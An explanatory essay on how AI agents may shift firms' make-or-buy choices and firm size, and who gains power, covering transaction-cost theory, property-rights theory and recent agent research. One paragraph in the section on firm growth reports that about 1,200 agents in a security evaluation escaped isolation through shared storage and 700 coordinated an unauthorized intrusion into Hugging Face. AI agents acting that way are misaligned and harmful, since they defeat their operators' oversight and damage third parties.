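# How AI agents could change what firms do, and who gains power from it

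## Why firms exist, and three measures of their power

A firm is an organization that produces goods or services for sale and directs the people and equipment it uses, instead of negotiating for each job. Some firms do nearly everything themselves, while others buy most of what they need. A clothing brand, for example, may own no factory. Economists call the line between what a firm does itself and what it buys from others the firm boundary. Choosing whether to do something in-house or buy it is a make-or-buy decision, such as when a restaurant decides whether to bake its own bread or have it delivered. A firm is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production or distribution, such as a wheat farm and a flour mill.

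AI agents have begun to affect these choices. An AI agent is software that takes a goal in ordinary language and carries out the steps itself, including dealing with other parties. Agents can attempt tasks such as finding a supplier, comparing quotes and checking an invoice, as well as much of what managers do inside a firm. Whether firms will shrink or grow as a result, and who will gain power, depends on why firms exist.

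### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase started from a gap in the textbooks of the time. They described an economy coordinated by prices, in which labor moves to wherever it earns more. But inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it. Coase asked why firms have managers at all if prices can coordinate production with nobody in charge.

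Coase answered that using the market has costs. A buyer has to discover the going prices, negotiate, and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, and also include the costs of finding a partner and of checking and enforcing the contract. Employment replaces a series of contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within limits and the employer settles the details later. This matters most when the buyer can't yet know what will need doing, which is why Coase thought it mattered more in hiring labor than in buying goods. A sales tax also makes using the market more expensive. It applies when one firm sells goods to another but not when the same goods move within a firm, so it gives firms a reason to grow that is unrelated to how well they produce.

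One giant firm does not make everything because managing also has a cost. Coase expected this cost to rise as a firm takes on more transactions, especially if they are scattered or unlike one another. Managers make more mistakes about where people and materials are most useful, and some people want higher pay to work in a large firm than in a small one. So a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it.

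A hypothetical furniture maker hires vans for its deliveries. Each route costs it $30 in phone calls, haggling and chasing late drivers. If it ran its own vans, the first route would take $10 of a manager's time, the second $20, the third $30 and the fourth $40, because each added route makes the schedule harder to manage. If the driving itself costs the same either way, the firm runs two routes itself, is indifferent about the third, and hires vans for the rest.

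Size here means the number of transactions a firm directs, not its headcount. A company of ten people that directs thousands of AI agents could be large in Coase's sense, though it would appear tiny in employment statistics. It is also unclear whether those agents are part of the firm, since the company may rent them on the market and then give them orders as it would an employee. Coase conceded that no sharp line separates a firm from a close contractual relationship, because direction is a matter of degree.

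Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms because they made it cheaper to direct work at a distance. He added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, so firms would shrink if the telephone lowered market costs more than management costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, and predicts significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. The prediction is reasonable, but it leaves open whether firms will make more or buy more, because agents could also lower the cost of managing work inside the firm, such as scheduling a warehouse.

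### When it pays to own the next stage

A weakness of Coase's idea was that, after the fact, almost any arrangement can look like a way of saving on some transaction cost. In *Transaction-Cost Economics*, the American economist Oliver Williamson (1979) addressed this by naming three features of a transaction that one can look for in advance: the investments specific to it, the uncertainty around it, and how often it recurs.

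A specific asset is one that loses much of its value if a particular partner walks away. A printer's machine that folds only one customer's cartons is a specific asset, and so is a bookkeeper's knowledge of one company's peculiar accounts, built up over years. Before the investment, many printers may compete for the job. Afterwards the customer and the printer are stuck with each other, and either can try hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner whose existing investment is worth little elsewhere. Skills can make partners as hard to replace as machines can. Williamson cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who saw a factory in Hungary run an imported machine for blowing light bulbs for a year without producing a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

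Uncertainty makes hold-up possible because it leaves gaps in the contract. Economists call such a contract incomplete. For example, a contract to renovate an old house cannot list everything the builder may find behind the plaster. If the builder finds a rotten beam after tearing out the kitchen, the owner can't easily switch to someone else. Two separate firms have to negotiate over what the contract omits, while inside one firm a boss can decide. The gaps would do little harm if the customer could replace the supplier immediately at no loss, so uncertainty matters mainly in combination with specific assets.

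Frequency determines whether a special arrangement is worth setting up. A restaurant that serves its own unusual bread every day can justify employing a baker, but a couple who want one wedding cake cannot, however particular they are about it. Frequency alone does not favor ownership, though: a restaurant content with ordinary rolls can keep buying them every morning for decades.

The best-known evidence comes from coal-burning power plants. A plant built beside a mine and the mine itself have no good alternative to trading with each other. The Nobel Prize's *Economic governance*, the public summary of the research behind the 2009 economics prize, cites a finding that such a plant is about six times as likely as other coal-burning plants to be fully integrated with its supplier. Where other mines and plants are nearby, the firms tend to stay separate and sign fairly short, simple contracts.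 In his lecture for that prize, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006 and called them broadly corroborative. Williamson founded the theory, but his assessment rests on other researchers' reviews, and the Nobel summary also calls the support strong.

Williamson also differed from Coase on what stops firms from growing. Suppose a large firm buys a small supplier and promises to leave it alone except when stepping in helps both. If those promises could be enforced, the merged firm would never do worse than the two apart, but nobody can enforce them. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profit to itself, the supplier's managers have less reason to look after equipment that is no longer theirs, and office politics spreads. If Williamson is right, software that cuts administrative costs removes only some of the limits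 on firm size. A rival account, the property-rights theory, starts from who owns the scarce asset.

### What intermediaries do

Many transactions pass through a third party. *Market microstructure and intermediation* (Spulber, 1999) defines an intermediary as one who buys from suppliers to resell, or who helps buyers and sellers meet and transact. Record labels, publishers, brokers and online stores are all intermediaries. They make their money by charging to take on transaction costs that their customers would otherwise bear.

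Their simplest service is search, as when an estate agent knows who is selling. They also screen products, as a wine merchant does by tasting a hundred bottles and stocking ten. Zhong (2022), in *Market Structure of Intermediation*, explains that one skilled intermediary can save many consumers the work of screening, but those consumers must then find a skilled intermediary. Financing means paying before the money comes in, as a publisher does with an author's advance. Distribution covers the warehouses, stock and shelves.

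A marketplace may also enforce deals, for example by holding a buyer's payment until the parcel arrives and expelling sellers who cheat. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2001) models traders who are tempted to cheat one another and have no courts to turn to. In the model, a private intermediary working for profit can supply the information and punishment they lack. Under some conditions the traders are better off than with no enforcement, but the result still falls short of what would be best for everyone.

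*Middlemen in Search Equilibrium*, a survey of the theory by Gong, Qiao and Wright (2025), lists bargaining skill among the talents that can turn a trader into a middleman, along with recognizing quality, storing inventories and using credit. Bargaining skill fits less well with the others, because a middleman who is good only at bargaining may take a share of the trade without making it any easier.

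AI agents compete with some of these services far more directly than with others. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to search, screen, quote, negotiate and schedule at low cost, and to be adopted first where people already hire human agents or rely on matching platforms, as in real estate and job hunting. Advancing money and holding stock require capital, which software does not provide. Agents may also search poorly when the client's wishes are hard to put into words. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Liang in which AI agents search an unlimited pool of possible partners with a slightly wrong picture of the person they represent. When enough qualities matter, that person would do better to meet just two candidates face to face.

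### What agents can do in December 2026

AI agents are strongest at long tasks whose results a computer can check, and weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling in less than a year. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also included tasks without a clear right answer. When asked to design new tests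 of AI, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. METR (2026) found a similar split in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but probably could not fully automate AI research. The research group Epoch AI tests models on office work assigned to its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest leaders, met Epoch's standard for employees.

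Transaction costs include some work that is easy to check, such as matching an invoice to a contract. Deciding whether a new supplier will behave decently when something goes wrong is also part of these costs, but it is much harder to check, and it may take years to find out whether the decision was right.

### Three measures of power

Transaction-cost theory explains why a firm might be large, but it is less useful for explaining who benefits. According to the Nobel Prize summary, Williamson held that large corporations exist mainly because they are efficient, and that governments should deal with abuses directly instead of capping size. Even if this is right, we need a way to tell whether power in an industry has become more dispersed or more concentrated, and counting firms is not enough. Three measures used together work better than any one of them alone.

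One measure is the *number and size of firms*, including concentration, the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms. Firms at each stage of production and sale have to be counted separately, because the number of makers can grow while the shops that sell their goods disappear.

One measure of power is *who keeps the profit*. Producers and intermediaries share the money left after costs, and competition may force them to pass some of it on to buyers as lower prices.

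*Who can exclude others or set the terms.* A firm has this power if it can shut out a rival, change a fee, or rewrite the rules, and those affected have no alternative. It can have this power before it uses it. A store that charges almost nothing while it gathers customers earns little, but it may already be able to decide who can reach them.

The measures can move in different directions, as a hypothetical candle market shows. A candle sells for $20 and costs $12 to make, leaving $8 in profit. At first, ten makers sell through a hundred gift shops, and on each candle the shop keeps $3 and the maker keeps $5. Then an online store makes it easy for anyone to list a candle, a thousand people start making them, and the gift shops close. The price stays at $20, with $6 of the profit now going to the store and $2 to the maker. Candle making is less concentrated than ever, but most of the profit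 goes to one company, which can remove any maker from its listings overnight.

We can ask four questions about any industry that a new technology has changed: what became cheap, what stayed scarce, who owned the scarce thing, and what happened to the number and size of firms, to profit, and to the power to exclude. The three measures cover only the last question. In the candle example, reaching a buyer became cheap, the place where buyers look first stayed scarce, and the store owned that place. The answers are messier for real industries. Recorded music, books, and film and television have been through digitization, in which making, copying and distributing a product moved to computers and the internet, so their results are largely on record. The change is still under way in online shopping, legal services, software and the AI industry itself, where evidence on who keeps the profit will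 probably come later than evidence on what became cheap.

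## Do agents cut the cost of markets or the cost of management?

AI agents can cut both the cost of using markets and the cost of managing a firm, as the telephone could in Coase's day. The first saving tends to shrink firms and the second tends to enlarge them, which is why economists who agree that agents will be cheap still disagree about whether firms will shrink or grow.

### The make-or-buy threshold

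Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, describe the choice for a company that needs the same kind of legal work many times a year, but their arithmetic fits any recurring job. Doing the work in-house costs a fixed amount each year, F, to maintain the knowledge and oversight, plus an amount c for each job. Buying costs p per job, which has to cover the effort of finding and checking a supplier as well as the supplier's bill. Each job done in-house therefore saves p − c, and the fixed cost pays for itself once the company has at least this many jobs a year:

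q* = F / (p − c)

Suppose an outside firm charges $500 to review a contract, while an in-house team would cost $300,000 a year plus $100 a review. The in-house team is cheaper above 750 reviews a year. AI then halves the team's fixed cost and cuts its cost per review to $50. Later the outside firms adopt the same AI, and competition forces their price down to $150.

| Stage | F | p | c | Threshold | Company with 500 reviews | Company with 1,000 reviews |
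|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | $500 | $100 | 750 | buys | does its own |
| AI cuts in-house costs | $150,000 | $500 | $50 | 333 | does its own | does its own |
| Suppliers cut their price | $150,000 | $150 | $50 | 1,500 | buys | buys |

The company with 500 reviews first buys them, then brings the work in-house, and then goes back to an outside firm. The company with 1,000 reviews has its own team from the start and closes it at the end. The threshold falls when F shrinks by a larger percentage than the gap between p and c, and it rises when the gap shrinks by a larger percentage than F. Here F fell by half, while the gap widened from $400 to $450 and then narrowed to $100. An outside price of $250 would have been enough to bring the threshold back to 750.

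Whether firms outsource more or less therefore depends on how far suppliers cut their prices, which depends partly on how hard they compete. Suppliers with few rivals may keep the savings, which gives their customers a reason to do the work themselves. The quality of the AI alone doesn't determine the outcome, because suppliers and customers can both use it.

The formula covers one kind of work at a time, so a company can bring routine reviews in-house while it continues to buy advice on mergers. Zhang and colleagues also point out that existing in-house staff may handle more work, in which case employment figures would not show the change. The amount of work can change too. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to lead people to attempt things that were not worth the trouble before, and a company that pays $150 for a review instead of $500 may well order more of them. The formula also leaves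 out hold-up. A supplier who charges $150 today but will be hard to replace next year could end up costing more.

### Why firms might shrink

The phrase "Coasean singularity" suggests a point at which agents lower the cost of using markets so much that firms lose much of their reason to exist. Shahidi and colleagues put a question mark after the phrase in their title, and they predict a more modest change.

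They expect agents to help most where there are many possible partners, where judging each one takes a lot of work, or where one side trades far more often than the other. A family might buy a house once a decade from people who sell houses every week. An agent that draws on millions of past sales could give the family some of the experience it lacks. A purchasing department comparing software suppliers may look closely at only three or four, but an agent could read everything available about all of them.

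Agents could also change bargaining. People settle partly because haggling takes time they want for other things. An agent uses only computing power, so it can negotiate with many parties at once and start much earlier. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that opens talks in January 2026 over rentals for the summer of 2027. It is less clear that this saves anything once the other side has an agent too, because the two could use a lot of computing power to divide the same sum.

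Agents do worse when a client's wishes are complicated, so they suit house sellers, who mostly want a high price and a quick sale, better than house buyers. By the same reasoning, a firm could let an agent buy printer paper long before it let one choose an architect.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes a bolder case for small firms. Linking every supplier in a network directly to every other takes 190 links for 20 suppliers and 780 for 40. With a shared standard, each supplier needs only one link. Earlier standards often broke down when one company changed its software or used the same word for something different. AI agents can translate between companies' systems and repair broken connections. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect tiny specialists and thin coordinating companies to take over work from large firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They founded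 a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, but they state conditions under which they would be wrong, for example if a company gained control of the shared standard and restricted access to it.

Agents also create new costs. An applicant who has an agent write a tailored letter for every vacancy improves her own chances, but when everybody does it, employers receive so many applications that picking the right person becomes harder. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and it arises because the sender doesn't pay for the reader's time. The same could happen with requests for quotes. A supplier who gets ten thousand automated inquiries for every real order may start charging for quotes or ignoring strangers. The network company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge automated visitors for access. Such fees reduce the number of automated requests, but they also restore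 part of the cost that agents had removed.

Sellers can respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare, for example by splitting a price into a low headline figure and several fees. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences by letting buyers compare shops with a click, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely failed to happen. They add that agents may widen the differences, because a buyer whose agent has found exactly the right product is less willing to switch to a cheaper one.

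Some market costs may also persist because someone profits from them. Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that agents could make communication between buyers and sellers almost free, but that large platforms can prevent this by restricting which agents may talk to each other. Customers would then find it as hard to leave as before, and the outside price in the make-or-buy formula would stay high for reasons that better AI can't remove.

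### Why firms might grow

Hadfield and Koh start from the cost of management, the other half of Coase's comparison. To them, the limits on a firm's growth seem to come from human traits. People pass on information slowly and know more than they can put into words, and many would rather do less work, so somebody has to watch them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. A firm staffed with such agents might avoid the rising management costs that Coase thought would limit its growth.

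Hadfield and Koh distinguish scale, which means producing more of the same thing, from scope, which means entering more industries. Scale favors a large firm if its cost per unit keeps falling as it produces more. Agents could keep that cost falling because they generate data as they work, which the firm can use to improve them. A restaurant chain that finds a better way to plan its kitchens has to retrain thousands of cooks, but a firm that improves one agent can copy the improvement to all the others. The argument requires agents to keep improving long after a person would have stopped learning from more of the same data, which Hadfield and Koh assume rather than measure.

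A large firm gains from operating in many industries if skill in one carries over to another, or if it becomes cheaper to run very different activities in one firm. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can combine their capabilities by merging or divide them by splitting. In the model, the economy jumps from many specialized firms to a few very broad ones as the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm falls and similar capabilities become valuable in different markets. They compare the jump to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Water at two degrees looks much like water at ten, so several years without much change in firms would be weak evidence against a prediction of this kind.

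A company that operates in fifty industries may face tough rivals in all of them, so breadth doesn't necessarily give a firm power. Hadfield and Koh say that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of firm size. It distinguishes competence from coordination, two abilities that discussions of AI usually conflate. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding, while coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or working at cross-purposes. In the paper's illustrative economy, larger teams gain from dividing up the work and building on what colleagues have done, but each member also has to divide their attention among more people. As a result, output per worker rises with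 team size at first and then falls.

Competence multiplies output by the same factor at every size, so it can't move the peak. If y stands for the average coordination ability in the firm, the best size m* is

m* = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

With y at 0.75, the value Imas and colleagues give to ordinary workers, the best firm size is six people. Raising y to 0.80 increases it to only about eight, but the same improvement from 0.94 to 0.99 increases it from 28 to 174. Above 1 there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. The figure of 1.75 is an illustration, and Imas and colleagues call the formula somewhat ad hoc. It is still useful for showing that small improvements in coordination barely change the best size when y is low but change it greatly as y approaches 1.

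The model then adds AI agents that any firm can copy at a fixed price. Agents that match the average person in both task skill and coordination form firms of about seven copies. Making them better than every human at every task raises what those firms produce but doesn't make them larger. But if coordination rises above 1 and demand is large enough, a single giant firm takes over the market, even when its agents have only modest skills. Smaller markets can still support human firms, because a giant firm can't sell enough there to reach its full advantage.

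Imas and colleagues describe a possible path on which firms first shrink, because each manager can do more with agents, then jump in size when coordination passes the threshold. After that they shrink again, because fewer and fewer agents can meet market demand. Wages can change before firm size does. In the paper's example, agents of average human ability cut specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90 units even though nobody loses a job. In a November summary of the work, Imas expected AI to affect wages before it affected market structure or employment.

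How close are real agents to the threshold? Copies of one model can hand each other an entire codebase or a complete record of their work, which no human colleague can do. But 2025 tests cited by Imas and colleagues found that teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost context or worked at cross purposes. Those systems are now more than a year old. In a September 2026 interview, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents working for longer.

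Better communication among agents may not always be good for their owner. During a security evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. According to Imas and colleagues, 700 of them then coordinated an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few human teams could organize on that scale, but nobody had asked the agents to do this, and an owner who has to guard against such behavior still has management costs.

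There is also some evidence that AI agents, like humans, run into limits on organization. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, takes an existing catalog of failures, drawn from 1,642 records of AI teams at work, and sorts them by the problems that any organization has to solve. Nearly all the failures fit into these categories. AI teams therefore seem to face the same problems as human organizations, though they may still find cheaper solutions.

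The DeepMind model assumes that firms take prices as given and only break even, so the giant firm earns no monopoly profit however large it gets. The model is therefore of some use for studying the number and size of firms, but of very little use for studying power, such as who keeps the profit or who can shut out rivals.

### Passing hard problems up

Measuring coordination with a single number leaves out what managers and experts do. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, the Spanish economist Luis Garicano (2000) explains the layers of a firm as a way of saving experts' time. Workers handle the common problems and pass the hard ones up to someone who knows more. For example, a nurse treats most minor injuries and calls a doctor for the rest, so the doctor has more time for cases that need one.

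In a simple version, each worker meets one problem a day and an expert needs a tenth of a day to answer a question. If workers solve 80% of problems alone, each worker takes up a fiftieth of the expert's day, so one expert can support 50 workers. If they solve 90%, the expert can support 100. Halving the time per answer while workers still solve 80% also raises the number to 100.

When looking things up becomes easier, workers can solve more problems themselves and need fewer experts, but when asking an expert becomes easier, firms can employ workers who know less and send more questions upward. AI agents make both easier, because a worker can use them as a reference book or as an expert to consult. Easier communication doesn't necessarily make firms larger. In Dessein and Galeotti's model of organizations whose members have limited attention, better communication technology may lead to smaller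 but more adaptive organizations.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) add autonomous AI agents to a hierarchy of this kind. The effect on firm size depends on whether the AI's knowledge is at about the workers' level or the experts' level. AI at the workers' level takes over routine jobs, and the best workers move up to solving hard problems. The workers who remain need help more often, so each expert can support fewer of them and firms shrink. AI at the experts' level pushes some experts into routine jobs, where they rarely need help, so each problem solver can support a larger team and firms grow.

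This gives a second reason to expect a reversal. Imas and colleagues see leaner startups and flatter hierarchies today, which fits the early stage of both models. Extrapolating that trend would be risky, because in both models more capable AI can later produce larger firms.

### Verification and accountability

Someone also has to check whether the work is good. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the result, because verification still depends on human attention and experience. If agents draft a thousand contracts a day and the company's lawyer can check only twenty, the company can safely sign only those twenty.

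Whether expensive verification favors making or buying depends on when the check has to happen. A company can test a batch of bolts on delivery, so it loses little by buying them. A bridge weld is harder to judge from the outside, so a builder may want its own people there during the work. Agents that make finished work easier to inspect would help outside suppliers, but agents that only speed up production would not weaken this reason to do the work in-house.

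Checking becomes harder when several suppliers contribute to one result. A conference's caterer, hotel and bus company may all keep their contracts, yet the buses arrive after lunch. Klein and Wieczorek distinguish the cost of checking each part from the cost of checking that the parts fit together. A company can reuse a test for the parts, but a new combination of suppliers may need a new check. They predict a shift to small specialists only if the cost of verifying a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. Otherwise, one firm that controls every part has the advantage.

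Verification may not remain a human job. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of a chain of decision makers, each of whom may correct an earlier mistake or introduce a new one. The best order depends on the ratio of each one's correction rate to their rate of new errors. A checker who catches 60% of errors but introduces new ones in 5% of cases has a ratio of 12, while one who catches 30% and introduces new ones in 1% has a ratio of 30. The second checker should go last, despite catching half as many errors. Hadfield and Koh thought in 2025 that the last checker would probably be a person, but said better AI could reverse the order.

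Accountability is a separate problem, because even a perfect check doesn't determine who pays when something goes wrong. One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" won't foresee much of what it does. Another solution is to let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation. The agent would then need assets of its own that a court could seize.

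Both solutions require someone with money. A hospital that buys scheduling software wants a supplier who can pay for a serious mistake, but a one-person company with a hundred agents may have no assets to lose. This gives large, established firms an advantage unrelated to how well they produce. It may also create work for a new kind of intermediary that insures small suppliers or guarantees what their agents do.

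### What earlier computers did

Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1980s. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1987) forecast that computers would shift activity from firms to markets. Outside suppliers can often produce more cheaply because they serve many customers, but dealing with them takes more coordination than producing in-house. So even if computers cut coordination costs by the same percentage everywhere, they save more money on buying than on producing in-house.

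Suppose buying a part costs a company $120 ($80 for production and $40 for coordination), while making it costs $110 ($100 for production and $10 for coordination). The company makes the part. If computers halve both coordination costs, buying costs $100 and making costs $105, so the company switches to buying even though both coordination costs fell by the same proportion. The same logic applies to AI agents if they don't change production costs. That assumption was reasonable for an electronic ordering system, but it is much weaker for agents that also do the production work.

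The early evidence supported the forecast. Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and Kambil (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, compared investment in information technology (IT) across American industries with several measures of firm size. In industries that invested more, the average firm later became smaller, and the effect was clearest after a few years. The delay makes sense if companies need time to find suppliers and close departments. But many of these industries were also facing new foreign competition, so comparing them can't show that IT caused the whole decline.

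Later research suggests that computers favor large firms. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used American census records to show that the four largest firms in the average manufacturing industry raised their share of sales from about 38% to about 43% between 1982 and 2012. The increase in retail was much larger. Concentration rose more in industries with faster technological progress, but the study measured progress partly by patents, so it is only indirect evidence about computers. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) examined IT directly and linked heavier use to larger firms and more concentrated industries. Here too, the cause could run the other way, because companies that expect to grow have good reason to buy more computers.

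Both sets of findings can be true of the same industry because they measure different things. An industry could start with ten firms that have sales of $10 million each, so that the top four have 40% of the market. Years later, it might have four firms that sell $15 million each and forty new ones that sell $1 million each. Total sales are still $100 million, and the average firm has shrunk from $10 million to about $2.3 million, but the top four now have 60% of the market. Employment figures can further hide the leaders' growing share if they sell more without hiring many people.

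The uses of computers also changed. An electronic ordering system makes it easier to deal with another company. Software that runs a pharmacy's refills lets a chain improve the process once and copy it to every branch overnight, which is worth more to a chain with a thousand branches than to one with three. This change fits the timing of the studies, though none of them tests it directly. AI agents can serve both uses, so very small companies could easily multiply while a few large ones take a growing share of sales.

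## Who owns what agents cannot replace: the property-rights theory

When one firm buys another, it is not obvious why the two sides should stop taking advantage of each other. A supplier who used to hold out for a higher price can, as an employee, hold out for a higher salary. Grossman and Hart (1986) raised this objection to transaction-cost theory in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* and asked what changes when one firm buys another. Their answer, which became known as the property-rights theory, is that the buyer gains control of assets, which strengthens its position in every later negotiation. The theory therefore deals directly with who gets the money, which models of firm size mostly leave out.

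### Ownership fills the gaps in a contract

When a contract doesn't specify how an asset will be used, the asset's owner decides. Economists call this power residual control rights. Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a second printing would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second printing, so whoever owns the press decides whether to run it again. The second printing will probably go ahead either way, since both sides can gain from it, but the printer can charge more if the printer owns the press.

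The greater harm comes earlier, when people foresee this and invest differently to avoid it. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) returns to the power plant beside a coal mine. Ten years after the plant opens, high-ash coal may turn out to be expensive to burn but cheap to dig, and the contract may set no limit on ash. The mine's owner can then charge heavily for cleaner coal, because bringing it in from elsewhere costs even more. A careful investor foresees this hold-up and builds the plant halfway between several mines, accepting higher transport costs to avoid depending on any one of them.

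Buying the mine in advance would solve that problem, because the plant's owner could order the cleaner coal and dismiss a mine manager who refused. But a manager who owns her mine profits from any idea for running it better. An employee has less reason to come up with ideas, because her boss can demand part of the gain in return for permission to try them.

None of this would matter if contracts could cover the investments themselves, because the mine could then pay the plant's owner to build next door. The theory is about investments that a court can't easily check, such as effort, care or learning a particular neighborhood's eating habits.

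A hypothetical café chain works with the manager of one café. She could spend $30,000 worth of her time learning what the neighborhood likes, which would add $50,000 to the profit they make together. If she owned the café and left the chain, the knowledge would still earn her $30,000, but without a café it would earn her nothing. The chain could spend $35,000 adapting its recipes and ordering system to this café, which would add $60,000 to their joint profit. If the chain owned the café and ran it with someone else, the changes would still earn it $40,000, but if it lost the café they would earn it nothing.

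The two parties bargain over the profit after investing, and each gets what they could earn alone plus half of what the two gain by staying together. An investor's return is therefore halfway between what the investment adds to their joint profit and what it would add to the investor's own earnings if the two parted.

| Owner of the café | Manager's return on $30,000 | Chain's return on $35,000 | Who invests | Net gain |
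|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | $40,000 | $30,000 | manager only | $20,000 |
| Chain | $25,000 | $50,000 | chain only | $25,000 |

Both investments are worth making, but neither form of ownership produces both. The chain should own the café because its investment matters more. If that investment added $50,000 to joint profit instead of $60,000, the manager should own the café.

Coase and Williamson attributed the limits on firms' size to the burdens of running a large organization. In the property-rights theory, a merger's drawback and benefit come from the same transfer of control, because the seller loses whatever control the buyer gains. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, repeats a comparison of assets to bargaining chips: it would be wonderful if both sides could hold the same chip, but they can't.

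### The power to shut people out

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership of an asset solely as the power to keep other people from using it. People who need the asset to be productive therefore have a reason to please its owner. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the machines and the other workers, whereas a customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

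Their example is a yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board, but worth nothing anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, which is 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him and gets 120, so he learns it. Plenty of other people could steer, so the skipper has a claim on the money only if he owns the yacht.

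AI agents could put many more people in the skipper's position. Hart points out that buying the coal mine achieves little if only the present manager can run it, because she can still demand a huge raise. Grossman and Hart make the same point about a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer. If an agent could do that lawyer's work, the firm's name and client list would be worth owning without the lawyer. When agents can replace people, those people lose bargaining power to the owners of whatever is still irreplaceable.

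Grossman and Hart tested their theory on insurance, where the asset is the list of clients. Some sales agents own their lists and can move a customer to another insurer, while others must give up the list if they leave. In the 1980s, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, such as car and fire policies, but only about 12% for life insurance. This fits the theory, because whether a driver renews depends partly on how well the agent handled the last claim, so the agent needs some assurance of being paid for that care later. People rarely switch life insurers, and hardly ever because of how the agent handled a claim.

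A weakness of the theory is that its predictions depend on the bargaining rule it assumes. Moore, who helped build the theory, notes that they can change radically under a different rule. For example, if the option to leave counts only when leaving pays more than half the joint profit, an owner with a worse option gets nothing extra for owning the asset. The exact numbers from these models are therefore less reliable than the direction of the effects they predict.

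### When local knowledge can travel

In the café example, the manager was strong because she could learn things about the neighborhood that the chain couldn't. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point against central planning. He argued that much useful knowledge is local, fleeting or hard to put into words, so the people who have it should make the decisions. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what remains of this argument if AI can collect such knowledge and process it in one place. They mean AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can, which today's agents can't do.

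Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with an asset such as a café. All three can make investments that no contract can specify. Whether the managers should own their cafés or headquarters should own both depends on two numbers. The gain from coordination, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when one party directs both cafés. A manager's independence, α, is the share of her productivity with headquarters that she could achieve with her café but without headquarters.

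The model divides the profit using the Shapley value, which gives each person the average amount they would add if everyone joined the group in random order. Three people can arrive in six orders. In three of them, the manager comes before headquarters and adds only what she can do alone. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in two she comes last. When she comes last, she adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so only the other four orders affect the comparison.

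Call what her effort adds alongside headquarters 1. If she owns her café, those four orders are worth 1 + 3α to her. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone, but her effort alongside headquarters is worth λ. Central ownership gives her more reason to invest if

λ > 1 + 3α

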